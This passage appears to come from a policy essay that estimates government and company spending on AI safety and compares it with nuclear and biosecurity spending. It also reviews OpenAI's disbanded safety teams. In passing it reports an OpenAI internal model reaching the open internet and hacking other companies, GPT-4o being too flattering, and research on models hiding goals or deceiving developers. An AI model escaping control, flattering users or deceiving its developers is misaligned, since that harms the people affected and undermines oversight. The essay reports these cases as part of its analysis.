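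Some of CAISI's work has little to do with preventing catastrophes. Three of its five focus areas are spreading AI through the American economy, promoting American AI abroad and tracking competition with China (NIST, 2026). The other two are secure deployment and protecting American AI from adversaries. CAISI's testing for cyber, chemical and biological threats clearly passes the purpose test, but its work on exports doesn't. NIST doesn't publish a breakdown of CAISI's budget, so the totals below include all of it. The budget is small enough that this makes little difference.

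The centre may soon get more money. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts its current budget at $11 million and the request for 2027 at $28 million. A House committee has unanimously backed a bill to authorise $20 million a year until 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that insufficient and proposed an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right figure. Even if the bill passes, Congress must still appropriate the money. It was still negotiating the 2027 budget in November, according to Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*.

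### The $84 million recommendation

In May 2026, Jonah Weinbaum and Arthur Tellis of the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, estimated that CAISI would need at least $84 million a year to carry out all its tasks under the government's AI Action Plan. They grouped the tasks into four areas, estimated the staff needed for each, and checked the result against the UK institute and other testing organisations.

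The calculation is simple enough to reproduce. It starts with 184 staff on salaries of $195,200, then multiplies by 1.8 to cover the other costs of employing them. It adds 10% for overheads, then another 18% of the new total, of which 10% is for contracts and grants and 8% is for computing:

$$184 \times \$195{,}200 \times 1.8 \times 1.10 \times 1.18 \approx \$84 \text{ million}$$

CAISI has about $15 million in 2026, made up of the $10 million appropriation and half of a $10 million loan from a government technology fund, because the loan covers two years. The recommended $84 million is $74 million more than the appropriation and $69 million more than the centre's whole budget. At IFP's cost per person, $15 million would pay for about 33 staff. The $28 million request for 2027 is close to the cost of IFP's "limited" version of the centre, which would need $26 million and run only basic tests.

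The $84 million estimate includes less than $6 million for computing, which looks low. The UK institute has warned that cheap tests can understate what a model can do and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). But the estimate also covers every task in a broad plan for the centre, including shaping international standards to favour American companies. A centre that worked only on catastrophic risks could manage with fewer people.

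Later in 2026, Fist, Khan and colleagues repeated the $84 million figure in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* and called it a minimum, because the centre might also have to manage the risks of AI systems that do AI research. They noted that another think tank, the America First Policy Institute, had recommended $50 million to $100 million. The two recommendations are similar in scale, but both come from groups that want a larger centre.

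IFP also claims that the US would have to spend $850 million a year to match the UK institute's share of total government spending, which seems too high. The UK government spends roughly £1.4 trillion a year and the US federal government roughly $7 trillion, so the US equivalent of the institute's £60 million is about $300 million. CAISI still gets only a twentieth of that.

### The European Union, Canada and Asia

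The European Commission's AI Office has a broader job than either institute. It enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models and promotes European AI research and industry. In May 2024 the Commission said the office would employ more than 140 people in five units, only one of them devoted to AI safety. If each person costs $200,000 a year, the office costs about $28 million a year. Perhaps half of that pays for safety research and supervising the most capable models.

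When Canada launched its AI safety institute in November 2024, it announced C$50 million over five years, or about US$7 million a year. The institute funds research at universities and in government laboratories. Singapore made the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University its AI safety institute. The centre had started in 2022 with S$50 million, which is about US$8 million a year if it covers five years, although some of it went to earlier work on privacy and data sharing.

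India's institute is a network of universities and other partners. In 2024 the Indian cabinet approved about ₹205 million (roughly $2.4 million) for "safe and trusted AI" as part of a five-year programme costing more than ₹100 billion. South Korea opened its institute inside a state research laboratory in November 2024 and planned for about 30 staff. Japan's institute, which opened earlier that year and publishes guides to testing AI, started with a similar number. If each staff member costs $200,000 a year, the Japanese and South Korean institutes would together cost about $12 million a year.

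| Body | Published money | Period | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | £60 million | One year, 2026–27 | Over 100 technical staff |
| US CAISI | about $15 million, including the loan | One year, 2026 | No figure |
| EU AI Office | No separate figure | | Over 140 planned in 2024 |
| Canada | C$50 million | Five years from 2024 | No figure |
| Singapore | S$50 million | Several years from 2022 | No figure |
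| India | about ₹205 million | Five years from 2024 | No figure |
| South Korea | No figure | | About 30 planned in 2024 |
| Japan | No figure | | About 30 at first |

Canada's institute has a yearly budget less than a tenth the size of Britain's, but would look nearly half as large if the multi-year sums were read as annual budgets.

### Research grants

The institutes provide much of the public money for outside researchers. The UK institute reports more than £15 million in grant funding. SC Magazine UK's *Government Offers AI Development Research Fund* described an earlier £5 million fund that offered up to £200,000 per project. These grants presumably come out of the institute's budget, so adding them to the £60 million would count them twice.

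The institute's Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems behave as intended, is even easier to double-count. It started in July 2025 with £15 million from a coalition that included the Canadian institute, Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business, and has since attracted more funding. The project adds nothing to the government total, because the Canadian contribution is already in Canada's budget and the contributions from charities and companies belong in the totals for those groups.

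Britain also funds AI safety through a separate agency, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Its Safeguarded AI programme aims to develop mathematical guarantees that an AI system will stay within safe limits. ARIA allotted the programme £59 million over several years, which is about $20 million a year if the programme lasts four years. Most of ARIA's programmes have nothing to do with AI safety, so its full £220 million budget for 2026–27 should not count as AI safety spending.

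The $10 million from 2023 is a reasonable estimate of the US National Science Foundation's current awards, but it is on the high side because part of the money came from charity and each award paid for several years of work.

General AI research budgets are much larger. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's main research funder, has committed £1.6 billion to AI over four years. UKRI says its strategy includes explainable AI and systems that keep a human involved, and some of that work could help with safety. But the strategy's stated aim is to turn AI research into better products and public services, so the spending fails the purpose test. The share that would pass the effect test is unknown and probably small.

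### Military testing, cybersecurity and consumer protection

Armed forces test AI systems to make sure they work. A drone that mistakes a bus for a tank is dangerous, but preventing that mistake is mostly ordinary engineering, like checking that a missile flies straight, so this testing fails the purpose test. Some military work deserves more weight, such as keeping AI out of nuclear launch decisions or testing whether AI agents obey an order to stop, but defence budgets don't list it separately.

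Testing whether AI helps people build weapons clearly counts as AI safety work. For 2025 the White House requested $37 million for the National Nuclear Security Administration to assess such misuse and evaluate language models. The request doesn't show how much Congress provided, and any money Congress did provide may also be part of the nuclear nonproliferation budget.

Cybersecurity reduces AI risk by making powerful models harder to steal and by limiting the damage that hackers using AI, or AI systems acting on their own, can do. The British government's Cyber Action Plan has £210 million in funding, three and a half times the AI Security Institute's yearly budget. But the plan protects public services from all hackers, and the government would need most of it even without AI. Its funding should therefore be discounted as heavily as ordinary hospital care is in the biosecurity count. Spending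 on defences built specifically against AI agents should count at a much higher rate.

Programmes against bias, fraud and misleading chatbots address real harms, but very few of these could become global catastrophes. The programmes also build some skills that are useful for preventing catastrophes, since an official who can audit a hiring system might later help to audit a more dangerous one. A small share of their spending could therefore count under the effect test, but none under the purpose test.

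### Could regulators make AI spending comparable with biodefence?

Critics of the 2024 nuclear comparison thought government spending on AI safety could reach billions of dollars if regulators were counted broadly. That would put it in the same range as biodefence spending.

It is implausible that government spending on AI safety matches spending on biosecurity, because that would take too many officials. At IFP's cost of about $350,000 per person, matching the narrow biosecurity total would take 6,300 full-time officials, and matching the $27 billion that 80,000 Hours gives for US biodefence would take 77,000. The EU AI Office planned for 140. The 27 EU countries must also name their own authorities to enforce the AI Act. If each country has 20 people working on it, that adds 540, most of whom will deal with ordinary products such as medical devices and hiring software.

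American states need even fewer staff. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require frontier AI companies to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. Only a handful of such companies exist, so a small team can read everything they publish. But IFP points out that neither law would have required OpenAI to disclose that one of its internal models reached the open internet and hacked into other companies' systems.

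Counting regulators' whole budgets as AI safety spending would not close the gap with biosecurity. Ofcom, which regulates British communications, and the Information Commissioner's Office, which protects personal data, expect about £352 million ($475 million) in fees between them in 2026–27. That is less than a tenth of the middle biosecurity total, and most of it pays for work on broadcasting, phone networks and privacy. An estimate that includes all of it should also add medicines regulators, food inspectors and laboratory inspectors to the biosecurity total, which would widen the gap again.

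A regulator with 50 staff can oblige companies to spend far more on safety than its own budget. This compliance spending belongs in the company total, and including it in the government total as well would count it twice.

### Three totals for government AI safety work

| Total | What it includes | Amount per year |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | The eight bodies above, with half of the EU AI Office, plus Safeguarded AI and an allowance for the National Science Foundation | about $170 million |
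| Middle | The narrow total plus the rest of the AI Office, NIST's other AI measurement work, weapons-misuse testing, and national and state enforcement | about $380 million |
| Broad | All public AI research, technology regulation and cybersecurity for public services worldwide | very roughly $40 billion |

The narrow total includes only spending that passes the purpose test, and more than half of it comes from the official British and American budgets. It leaves out China, several smaller national programmes and classified work. The omitted spending would have to be about $2 billion a year for AI safety to match the narrow biosecurity total, and about $3.5 billion to match the nuclear one.

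The middle total counts shared programmes in full, as the middle total for biosecurity does. It adds $14 million for the AI Office, $45 million for NIST and $118 million for 590 enforcement staff, 50 of them in American states. It also includes the $37 million requested for weapons-misuse testing, as if Congress had provided it. The staff numbers are guesses, but doubling the spending estimate for every body where it is based on headcount would raise the total only to about $540 million. That is still about a tenth of the middle total for biosecurity and a much smaller share of the nuclear total.

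The broad total for AI safety is extrapolated from Britain, where UK Research and Innovation's AI money, the two regulators' fees and the whole Cyber Action Plan come to about £960 million ($1.3 billion). Britain has a little over 3% of the world economy, so the world total would be about $40 billion if every country spent at the same rate. That is probably too high, because poorer countries spend less on such things and the cyber plan may cover several years. The $40 billion is about a third of the broad total for either nuclear or biological risk, so government spending on the three looks similar only if nearly everything loosely related to each risk is counted.

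## What companies spend on reactor safety and pandemic preparedness

An estimate that includes AI companies' safety teams must also include comparable private spending on nuclear and biological risk. Reactor operators spend billions of dollars a year on safety and security, but almost none of it makes nuclear war less likely. Drug companies and laboratories do work that is more relevant to pandemics, but nobody has a reliable figure for what they spend on it.

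### What reactor operators pay for

The best cost figures come from the United States, which has about a quarter of the world's nuclear power capacity. Security is the largest item with a published cost. *Security Investments Workshop* (Perkins, 2019), a presentation by the industry's trade body, put it at $1.15 billion for all American plants in 2017. Staffing makes up about 70% of a typical plant's yearly security budget, and each guard post costs about $356,000 a year. Plants have to be ready for well-trained attackers with automatic weapons, explosives, vehicle bombs and help from an insider.

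That total is old, but newer data suggest it is still about right. Capital projects at American reactors cost $5.44 billion in 2023, or $7.06 per megawatt-hour, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Nuclear Costs in Context* (2025). Operating costs were $19.38 per megawatt-hour, which comes to about $14.9 billion for the same output. Perkins put the running costs of security at 5.6% of operating costs. *Current Challenges, Constraints and Recommendations for Reducing Cost of Physical Security* (Yadav, Prescott and colleagues, 2019) put security at about 10% of operating and maintenance costs. Applied to the $14.9 billion, those percentages imply security spending of $0.8 billion and $1.5 billion a year.

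Reactor owners also pay for their own regulator. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) sets an annual fee of $5.55 million per reactor. Including charges for services such as inspections and licence reviews, the commission expects to collect about $686 million for power reactors that year. An estimate that already counts the commission's budget as government spending should leave these fees out.

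Peer review costs much less. The industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island to inspect plants and spread good practice. It has 300 staff and borrows about 60 more from the industry, as Gallier reported in *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026). INPO spent $113 million in 2024, according to its tax filing in ProPublica's *Institute Of Nuclear Power Operations*.

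| Item | Amount | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Guards and other security | $1.15 billion | 2017 |
| NRC fees for power reactors | $686 million | 2026 |
| Capital projects to meet regulations | $341 million | 2023 |
| INPO | $113 million | 2024 |
| Liability insurance premiums | about $80 million | 2025 |

These items add up to about $2.4 billion, with some overlap. For example, a new security fence could appear in both the first and third rows. The insurance figure assumes that all 54 sites pay the average premium of $1.5 million. Premiums mostly buy compensation after an accident, so they are the item that least clearly counts as safety spending.

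No reliable total exists for reactor safety spending, because the largest part has no separate budget. Cooling pumps, maintenance crews and control-room operators help prevent accidents, but a plant also needs them to produce electricity. Generating nuclear power in the United States cost a total of about $24.5 billion in 2023, so spending on reactor safety there lies somewhere between $2.4 billion and $24.5 billion.

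### The part that protects bomb material

A reactor accident can contaminate a region and force thousands of people from their homes, but it would not start a war between nuclear powers. Most power reactors run on uranium that is too weakly enriched for a bomb. Their guards mainly try to stop saboteurs from damaging the core or the spent fuel and releasing radiation. Spent fuel contains plutonium, but the fuel is dangerously radioactive, and a thief would need a chemical plant to extract the plutonium.

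Private companies hold some weapons-usable uranium. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Fuel Fabrication* lists two American plants licensed for it, one in Erwin, Tennessee, and one in Lynchburg, Virginia. Both work under government contracts, and according to Power Magazine, the Erwin plant's material is for naval propulsion and defence fuel. The figures above don't include these plants' security budgets. An average reactor site spends about $14 million a year on running its security. If each plant spends five times as much, together they spend $140 million, less than 4% of the narrow nuclear total of $3.7 billion. The government probably pays for most of this security through the price of the fuel.

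Britain's specialist police force for civil nuclear sites and material cost £178.7 million (about $241 million) in 2025–26, according to the UK Defence Journal's *Nuclear police costs rise as stress cases nearly double*. That includes guarding four non-nuclear energy sites. Much of the rest is relevant to proliferation, because the force guards Sellafield, which stores Britain's civil plutonium. But Sellafield is publicly owned, so its share of the cost isn't really private spending.

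The private share may grow because many new reactor designs need uranium enriched to between 5% and 20%, known as HALEU, and a rule the NRC proposed in June 2026 would require owners to protect it more carefully against theft. In *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026), the Union of Concerned Scientists condemned most of the proposal but welcomed this part, because terrorists could use such fuel to try to build a weapon.

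Private spending therefore adds very little to the nuclear total under the purpose test. A looser rule that counted the five items in the table would add about $10 billion a year, nearly three times the narrow total, if the rest of the world spends at the American rate. To be consistent, an estimate that included them would also have to count the harm from reactor accidents and AI companies' spending on lesser harms such as fraud.

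### Vaccines and antivirals without a steady market

Drug companies spend very roughly $300 billion a year on research and development, mostly for conditions that can't cause pandemics. Counting 1% of that as pandemic preparedness would add $3 billion to the biosecurity total, which is more than the narrow total of $2.2 billion. Nobody has measured the right percentage, so there is no reliable total for private biosecurity spending either.

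The percentage is probably low. Only about 10% of products that enter clinical trials reach the market, and the rate is often lower for difficult infectious diseases, according to IFPMA's *Strengthening global health security* (2026). IFPMA represents drug companies, which benefit when governments think their work is risky, but other industries also avoid expensive projects that usually fail. Unlike a successful cancer drug, which has patients every year, a drug against a virus that isn't yet spreading may have none for decades.

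Suppose a company could spend $100 million on trials of an antiviral that has a 10% chance of approval. If approved, the drug would make $2.1 billion if a pandemic arrived before the patent expired, which has a one-in-three chance of happening. An approved drug would therefore be worth $700 million on average, and the trials would be worth $70 million. The company would lose $30 million on average, so it would decline. But if the drug would prevent $300 billion of damage in a pandemic, the trials would be worth $10 billion to society on average, a hundred times their cost.

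Even $2.1 billion may be optimistic. In an emergency, one government may be the only large buyer in a country. It can cap the price or let other companies make the drug, and voters would probably approve. A company that expects this will invest even less beforehand, although everyone would be better off if it invested more.

Suppose a government signs an advance purchase contract, promising to buy enough of the antiviral for its stockpile to earn the company $1.2 billion if regulators approve the drug. A 10% chance of that is worth $120 million, so the trials are now worth running even if no pandemic comes. The government pays nothing under this "pull" incentive if the drug fails. It can also offer a "push" incentive by paying for some of the trials directly, which suits small companies that can't wait ten years for a reward.

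Companies have to believe the promise for as long as the research takes, but governments set their budgets every year, and Project BioShield, the main American buyer, already faces a proposed cut. The *2025 Implementation report* (2026) from IPPS, a secretariat that tracks work on pandemic vaccines, drugs and tests, lists reduced funding and inadequate incentives for private investment among the year's barriers to new treatments.

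Purchase contracts also make it easy to count the same spending twice. If a company spends $100 million on trials and later recovers it by selling to BioShield, the government total already includes that money. Only research that public buyers never pay for is additional private spending. Much of that research is for products with ordinary customers, such as seasonal flu vaccines, so it counts only under the effect test, if at all.

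### DNA screening, laboratories and continuity plans

Some companies make DNA from genetic sequences that customers send them. Someone could use this service to obtain parts of a dangerous virus, so careful companies compare each order with the genomes of known pathogens, have a specialist look at any match, and check who the customer is. This work clearly meets the purpose test.

Screening is probably cheap. If 100 companies each employ three screeners at $200,000 a year, the total is $60 million, under 3% of the narrow biosecurity total. These numbers are guesses, but the total could be several times higher without changing the comparison between fields. Companies have little incentive to screen, because they bear the cost and delay while everyone benefits, and a competitor that skips the checks can sell faster and for less.

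Laboratory biosafety covers filters, sealed cabinets, protective clothing and staff training. Most companies that work with microbes pay for some of it, including those that use harmless bacteria to make insulin. This spending reduces catastrophic risk only in the few laboratories that handle pathogens able to spread widely between people. Companies rarely report it separately from the other costs of the building.

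Business continuity plans keep a company running when many of its staff are ill or can't travel. A bank's plan for remote work mainly protects the bank, but an electricity company's plan to house its control-room staff on site could matter a great deal in an extreme pandemic, since hospitals and water supplies would fail without power. These plans mostly fail the purpose test, and only those for essential services deserve much weight under the effect test.

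### Liability, licences, customers and reputation

American law makes reactor owners pay for each other's accidents. Each site carries $500 million of private insurance, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. If the damage is greater, every owner in the country pays a share, up to about $158 million per reactor. Owners would pay this in instalments of at most $24.7 million a year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). Owners have a strong reason to support peer review, because even one whose plant is perfectly run could owe a large sum for someone else's mistake. The two layers of insurance cover at most about $16 billion, whether an accident does $20 billion of damage or $100 billion, and Congress would decide what to do about the rest.

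Liability can also discourage companies from preparing. A company that rushes out a vaccine in an emergency risks lawsuits over side effects, so the PREP Act, a 2005 American law, shields suppliers of emergency vaccines and drugs from most claims.

AI companies can be sued, but unlike reactor owners, they don't have to share the bill for one another's accidents. Families have already sued over chatbots' alleged role in suicides. Such lawsuits give companies a reason to prevent harms that are common enough to reach a court. They give less reason to prevent catastrophes, because a company worth $1 trillion can't pay for $10 trillion of damage, and a court may not be able to collect anything after the worst catastrophes.

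Licensing seems to be the strongest influence on what reactor owners spend. After the September 2001 attacks, the NRC demanded more guards and barriers. Yearly security costs rose from $831 million in 2006 to $1.74 billion in 2010, in constant dollars, then fell as owners finished building. Capital spending to meet regulations peaked at $2.52 billion in 2014, after the Fukushima disaster led to new requirements. By 2023 it had fallen by 86%.

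Spending required by regulation can also fall when the rules change. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) proposes looser rules that would save about $45 million to $52 million a year, roughly 4% of what owners spent on security in 2017. The Union of Concerned Scientists objects that owners could dismiss their armed response teams and rely on the local police. The NRC doesn't seem to expect many owners to do this, since its estimated savings are far below the roughly $640 million that security staffing cost in 2017. NRC staff have also recommended cutting security inspection hours by about half, according to Nuclear News' *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls* (2026).

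A drug licence, by contrast, stops a company from selling an unsafe vaccine but doesn't oblige anyone to develop one. AI companies are regulated even less. The Californian, New York and EU laws are much weaker than a system in which a company needs a regulator's approval before it builds or releases a model.

Customers rarely pay more for a product because it is safer for other people, and electricity from a well-guarded reactor is no better to them than electricity from a badly guarded one. At 31 of the 54 American nuclear plants, state regulators set prices that cover approved costs. These plants spent $9.63 per megawatt-hour on capital projects in 2023, while the 23 that sell in competitive markets spent $3.72. Operating costs, which include guards, were almost identical, at $19.31 for the regulated plants and $19.48 for the others. Both categories cover much more than safety, but the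 pattern is what one would expect if competition reduces the spending that owners can postpone and licences protect the rest.

AI companies sell in a competitive market without that protection. Their customers want models that follow instructions and keep data private, and some of the research behind this also helps prevent loss of control. But a business that buys a chatbot has much less reason to pay for tests of whether the chatbot could help a stranger make a pathogen.

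Reputation matters to all three industries, and in nuclear power one company's accident can damage the whole industry's reputation. After the Fukushima accident in Japan, Germany decided to close its own reactors. Newcomers also seem to value the industry's approval. In July 2026, TerraPower became the first advanced-reactor company to join INPO. AI companies have voluntarily done some similar things. OpenAI and Anthropic tested some of each other's models in 2025, and OpenAI brought in Redwood Research after the Hugging Face break-in. But reputation gives companies the strongest incentive when outsiders can see failures, and a company may be the only one to know that its model behaved badly in a private test.

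### Companies that work against the risk they create

The companies that create AI risk also do much of the work to reduce it, as has always been true of reactor safety and of safety in laboratories that handle pathogens. Nuclear war is similar, with governments in place of companies, since the agency that maintains America's warheads also runs its main nonproliferation programmes. Pandemics are the exception, because most of the risk comes from nature and potential attackers rather than from organisations that spend money on safety.

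A total for nuclear spending would include the cost of the guards at Erwin, even though their employer makes the fuel they protect. The fact that AI companies build the systems they are trying to make safe is likewise a poor reason to exclude their safety spending.

The larger difference is that AI companies have little outside supervision. The NRC has a budget of $971.5 million and about 1,580 full-time staff working directly on regulation. The American AI centre, the British institute and the EU AI Office have about $124 million a year between them, and only the EU office enforces any rules. The NRC has far more sites to inspect, so the comparison exaggerates the gap, but the difference in authority is just as large. A reactor owner needs the NRC's approval to have fewer guards than the rules require, whereas an AI company can usually move researchers from safety to product development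 without anyone else's approval.

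## How much of AI companies' safety work counts

AI companies use the word "safety" for work as different as studying a model's internal calculations and removing abusive messages. The leading companies don't publish safety budgets, so any total must be estimated from staff counts and guesses about pay. Staff costs plausibly fall between $110 million and $2.2 billion a year, depending mainly on which jobs count.

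### Eight kinds of safety work

Alignment research tries to make models pursue the goals people intend, even when nobody is watching. For example, researchers may train a model to hide a goal, then check whether their colleagues can find it. Interpretability researchers study the calculations inside a model to learn why it gave an answer, which might reveal that the model lied. Dangerous-capability testers check whether a model could break into computer systems, carry out AI research by itself or help someone make a biological weapon.

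Safeguards against misuse include training a model to refuse dangerous requests and filtering out those it would still answer. Information security protects the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from thieves who could remove those safeguards. Content moderators deal with scams, harassment and sexual images of children. Compliance staff write the safety plans and incident reports that laws such as California's SB 53 require, and policy staff advise and lobby governments.

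| Activity | Purpose test | Effect test | Would the company do it anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | Passes | Large but uncertain share | Partly |
| Interpretability | Passes | Uncertain share | Partly |
| Dangerous-capability testing | Passes | Large share if the results can stop a release | Partly, because of new laws |
| Safeguards against misuse | Passes for weapons and serious hacking | Large share for those threats | Partly |
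| Information security | Passes in part | Moderate share | Mostly |
| Content moderation | Fails | Almost none | Yes |
| Legal compliance | Passes for laws on catastrophic risk | Depends on enforcement | Yes, while the law lasts |
| Policy work | Passes if it seeks rules against catastrophe | Could be negative | Partly |

The purpose test has to apply to each project, not to the company's mission. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October so that it could sell shares to the public, gives the company's public-benefit purpose as the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI". If that mission were enough, Anthropic's entire budget would count as safety spending, including the salaries of its sales staff.

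The effect of a test depends on when it happens. In a survey for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), OpenAI said that outside testers had finished their work only after the model was in broad use inside the company. Such a test can still stop a dangerous public release, but it comes too late to prevent harm from that internal use.

Policy work is the hardest to score, because the same team may support one safety law and oppose another. The index's reviewers found that leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI gave the public reassurances about safety that didn't match their companies' commercial conduct or positions on legislation. Lobbying against a useful rule should count as zero, even if the company calls it safety work.

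### Work that helps to sell the product

Businesses want chatbots that follow instructions, don't invent facts, and resist prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to the model in a web page or email. Fortune described the overlap between Anthropic's research and these needs under the heading "Safety leads to sales". According to *Anthropic S-1* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), a ChatGPT-written analysis of the company's filing, Anthropic told investors that safety and interpretability help it win the trust of business customers.

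Safety work that companies do for commercial reasons should still count, but the motive matters for deciding what to fund next. Donors have little reason to fund research on prompt injection if companies would lose customers without it. They have more reason to fund research on models that deceive their developers, since customers may never notice that problem.

Companies also face commercial pressure to do less safety work. In *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, Mills (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares at valuations in the trillions, and that critics think the rewards for speed will always outweigh those for safety. Others she cited expect legal liability to keep companies careful, but liability is more likely to protect spending on content moderation than spending on reducing the worst risks.

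Some safety decisions cost money without appearing in any team's budget. According to Hetzscholdt's ChatGPT analysis, Anthropic delayed the initial training of a frontier model by more than a month to better protect its weights from theft. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the company's revenue at $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $5.6 billion a month. The delay postponed a future product without stopping current sales, so it probably cost much less than a month's revenue, but it could still have cost more than a year's pay for the whole safety staff.

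### Training on human feedback

The hardest activity to classify is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards answers that people prefer. In the usual version, a model writes two answers to a question and a person picks the better one. After collecting many such choices, engineers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict them. The reward model gives each answer a score *r*, and the predicted chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

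$$P(A \text{ preferred}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a two-point lead means an 88% chance. Engineers then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score higher, while keeping it fairly close to the original model.

The method began as alignment research. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind used it to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, with about 900 human judgements. A good backflip is hard to define in code but easy to recognise, and the researchers hoped people could guide more powerful systems in the same way. In 2022, OpenAI applied the method to GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters (another word for weights). Raters preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters that had learned from feedback to answers from the original model. That November, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained by a similar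 method.

Defenders of the research have a good case when they point to its purpose, which was to make AI systems do what people intend. It also gave companies a practical way to teach models to refuse dangerous requests, and gave researchers working systems for studying harder problems. Paul Christiano, one of the 2017 researchers, has argued that chatbots would soon have become useful without it. Engineers could, for example, have trained them on more written examples of good answers. He also argued that holding back an obvious improvement might only make later progress more sudden.

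Critics answer that the method turned an awkward text generator into a product that hundreds of millions of people wanted. ChatGPT's success attracted investors and rivals, which probably left less time to solve the remaining safety problems. The method also rewards answers that people approve of, which aren't always true or safe. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it made the model too flattering.

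Whether the research reduced risk overall depends on how much it sped up AI. Suppose it lowers the chance of a catastrophe by one percentage point, but each year of lost preparation raises the chance by half a point. The research would then reduce the risk by half a point if it brought powerful AI forward by one year, but increase it by half a point if it brought AI forward by three. Nobody has measured either effect, and the critics' claim about speed seems plausible enough that the method should get little or no weight under the effect test.

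The original research passes the purpose test, but the routine feedback training that companies do today fails, because they could not make a usable chatbot without it. The Future of Life Institute's survey also puts feedback training under "immediate product safety", separate from longer-term research. Work on how people can supervise models more capable than themselves passes, even when it uses human feedback. If companies spend $2 billion a year on raters and the engineers who use their choices, counting even half of that as safety spending would add $1 billion to the total, more than twice the middle estimate below.

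### What the companies publish

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) used publications to estimate how much companies care about safety. The study covered 59 posts on OpenAI's blog from 2016 to 2025, 86 on Anthropic's from 2021 to 2025, and 233 papers in DeepMind's index, which starts in 2023. The language model Gemini Flash 3 estimated from each title the probability that the topic was safety, capabilities or something else. An item counted as safety research if its safety probability rounded up to one. The study fitted a curve for each company to show how safety's share of its publications changed.

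Anthropic's share fell steadily, OpenAI's rose and DeepMind's rose slightly. According to the study, Anthropic's reputation as the safety company comes mostly from its output around 2023, and someone who judged only recent work might rank it level with OpenAI. The study's more innocent explanation for the fall is that Anthropic's product side may have begun to publish more.

The study warns against comparing the companies directly, because adding a paper to an index takes less effort than putting a post on a company's front page, and OpenAI seems to be choosier about its posts than Anthropic. According to the study, DeepMind's share most closely reflects how researchers spend their time. The study also counts every item equally, although one may describe a year's work by twenty people and another a week's work by one person.

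The trends are weak evidence for other reasons too. OpenAI published an average of about six of these posts a year, so a single post can move its yearly share by 17 percentage points. Many of Anthropic's safety posts appear only on a separate alignment site that the study didn't cover. And companies keep secret most of their work on making models more capable, so safety probably makes up a much larger share of what they publish than of what they do.

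### Staff counts and Anthropic's share-sale filing

Staff counts are better evidence of spending, but companies rarely give them. The Future of Life Institute asked each company how many full-time technical staff its safety teams had. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams without giving numbers. The Chinese company Z.ai answered "10+" for a team that works on immediate product safety, such as blocking misuse.

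The best outside count comes from Olson (2026), a March column titled *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*. It gives a rough total of 373 full-time safety staff at four companies, or 3.4% of more than 11,000 employees. OpenAI had about 200 and xAI two or three. A count like this misses engineers who work on safety part of the time, and it may include some people who deal with ordinary product problems.

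Anthropic's filing details its finances but seems to contain no separate figure for safety. Mowshowitz reported that the company had raised $141 billion, still had $131 billion, and had promised to spend roughly $800 billion on computing. None of his ten main findings is a safety budget. He thought Anthropic played down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. That is a reason for caution about its intentions, but companies also try to sound normal to investors in a prospectus.

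The filing does make it possible to convert any given share into dollars. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion and an operating loss of $0.7 billion, according to Hetzscholdt's analysis, so its operating costs were about $17 billion, or $34 billion a year. Each 1% that went to safety would be $340 million a year. Outsiders don't know whether the share is 1% or 10%, so Anthropic's safety spending alone, including computing, could be anywhere from $340 million to $3.4 billion a year.

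The same analysis puts Anthropic's share-based pay at about $2.2 billion for the half-year. If the company had 5,000 employees on average, that is $880,000 per employee per year, on top of salary. Estimates based on salaries alone could therefore be far too low.

### OpenAI's disbanded teams

OpenAI created its Superalignment team in 2023 to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and dissolved it in May 2024. One of the team's leaders, Jan Leike, resigned, complained that products had taken priority over safety, and went to Anthropic. In October 2024 OpenAI also closed its AGI Readiness team, which advised the company on whether it and the world were ready for AI that matches human abilities.

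OpenAI reorganised again in July 2026. Its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left as the company merged safety with research (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). The Financial Times and OpenAI agree that senior staff in existing teams now handle areas such as biological and cyber risk.

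Disbanding a team can leave spending unchanged. If 30 people leave a central team and do the same work in three other teams, the company still pays 30 people. Constantin found no sign that anyone had lost a job in the 2026 change. When a researcher moves to a rival, as Leike did, the industry's total spending also stays about the same. But the work may achieve less, because nobody in the three new teams has to consider how a model's hacking skill and its knowledge of biology might combine. Outsiders also find it harder to count the staff.

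### Money spent and risk reduced

The Future of Life Institute grades companies on what they do about safety. In July 2026, a panel of seven experts scored nine companies on 37 indicators.

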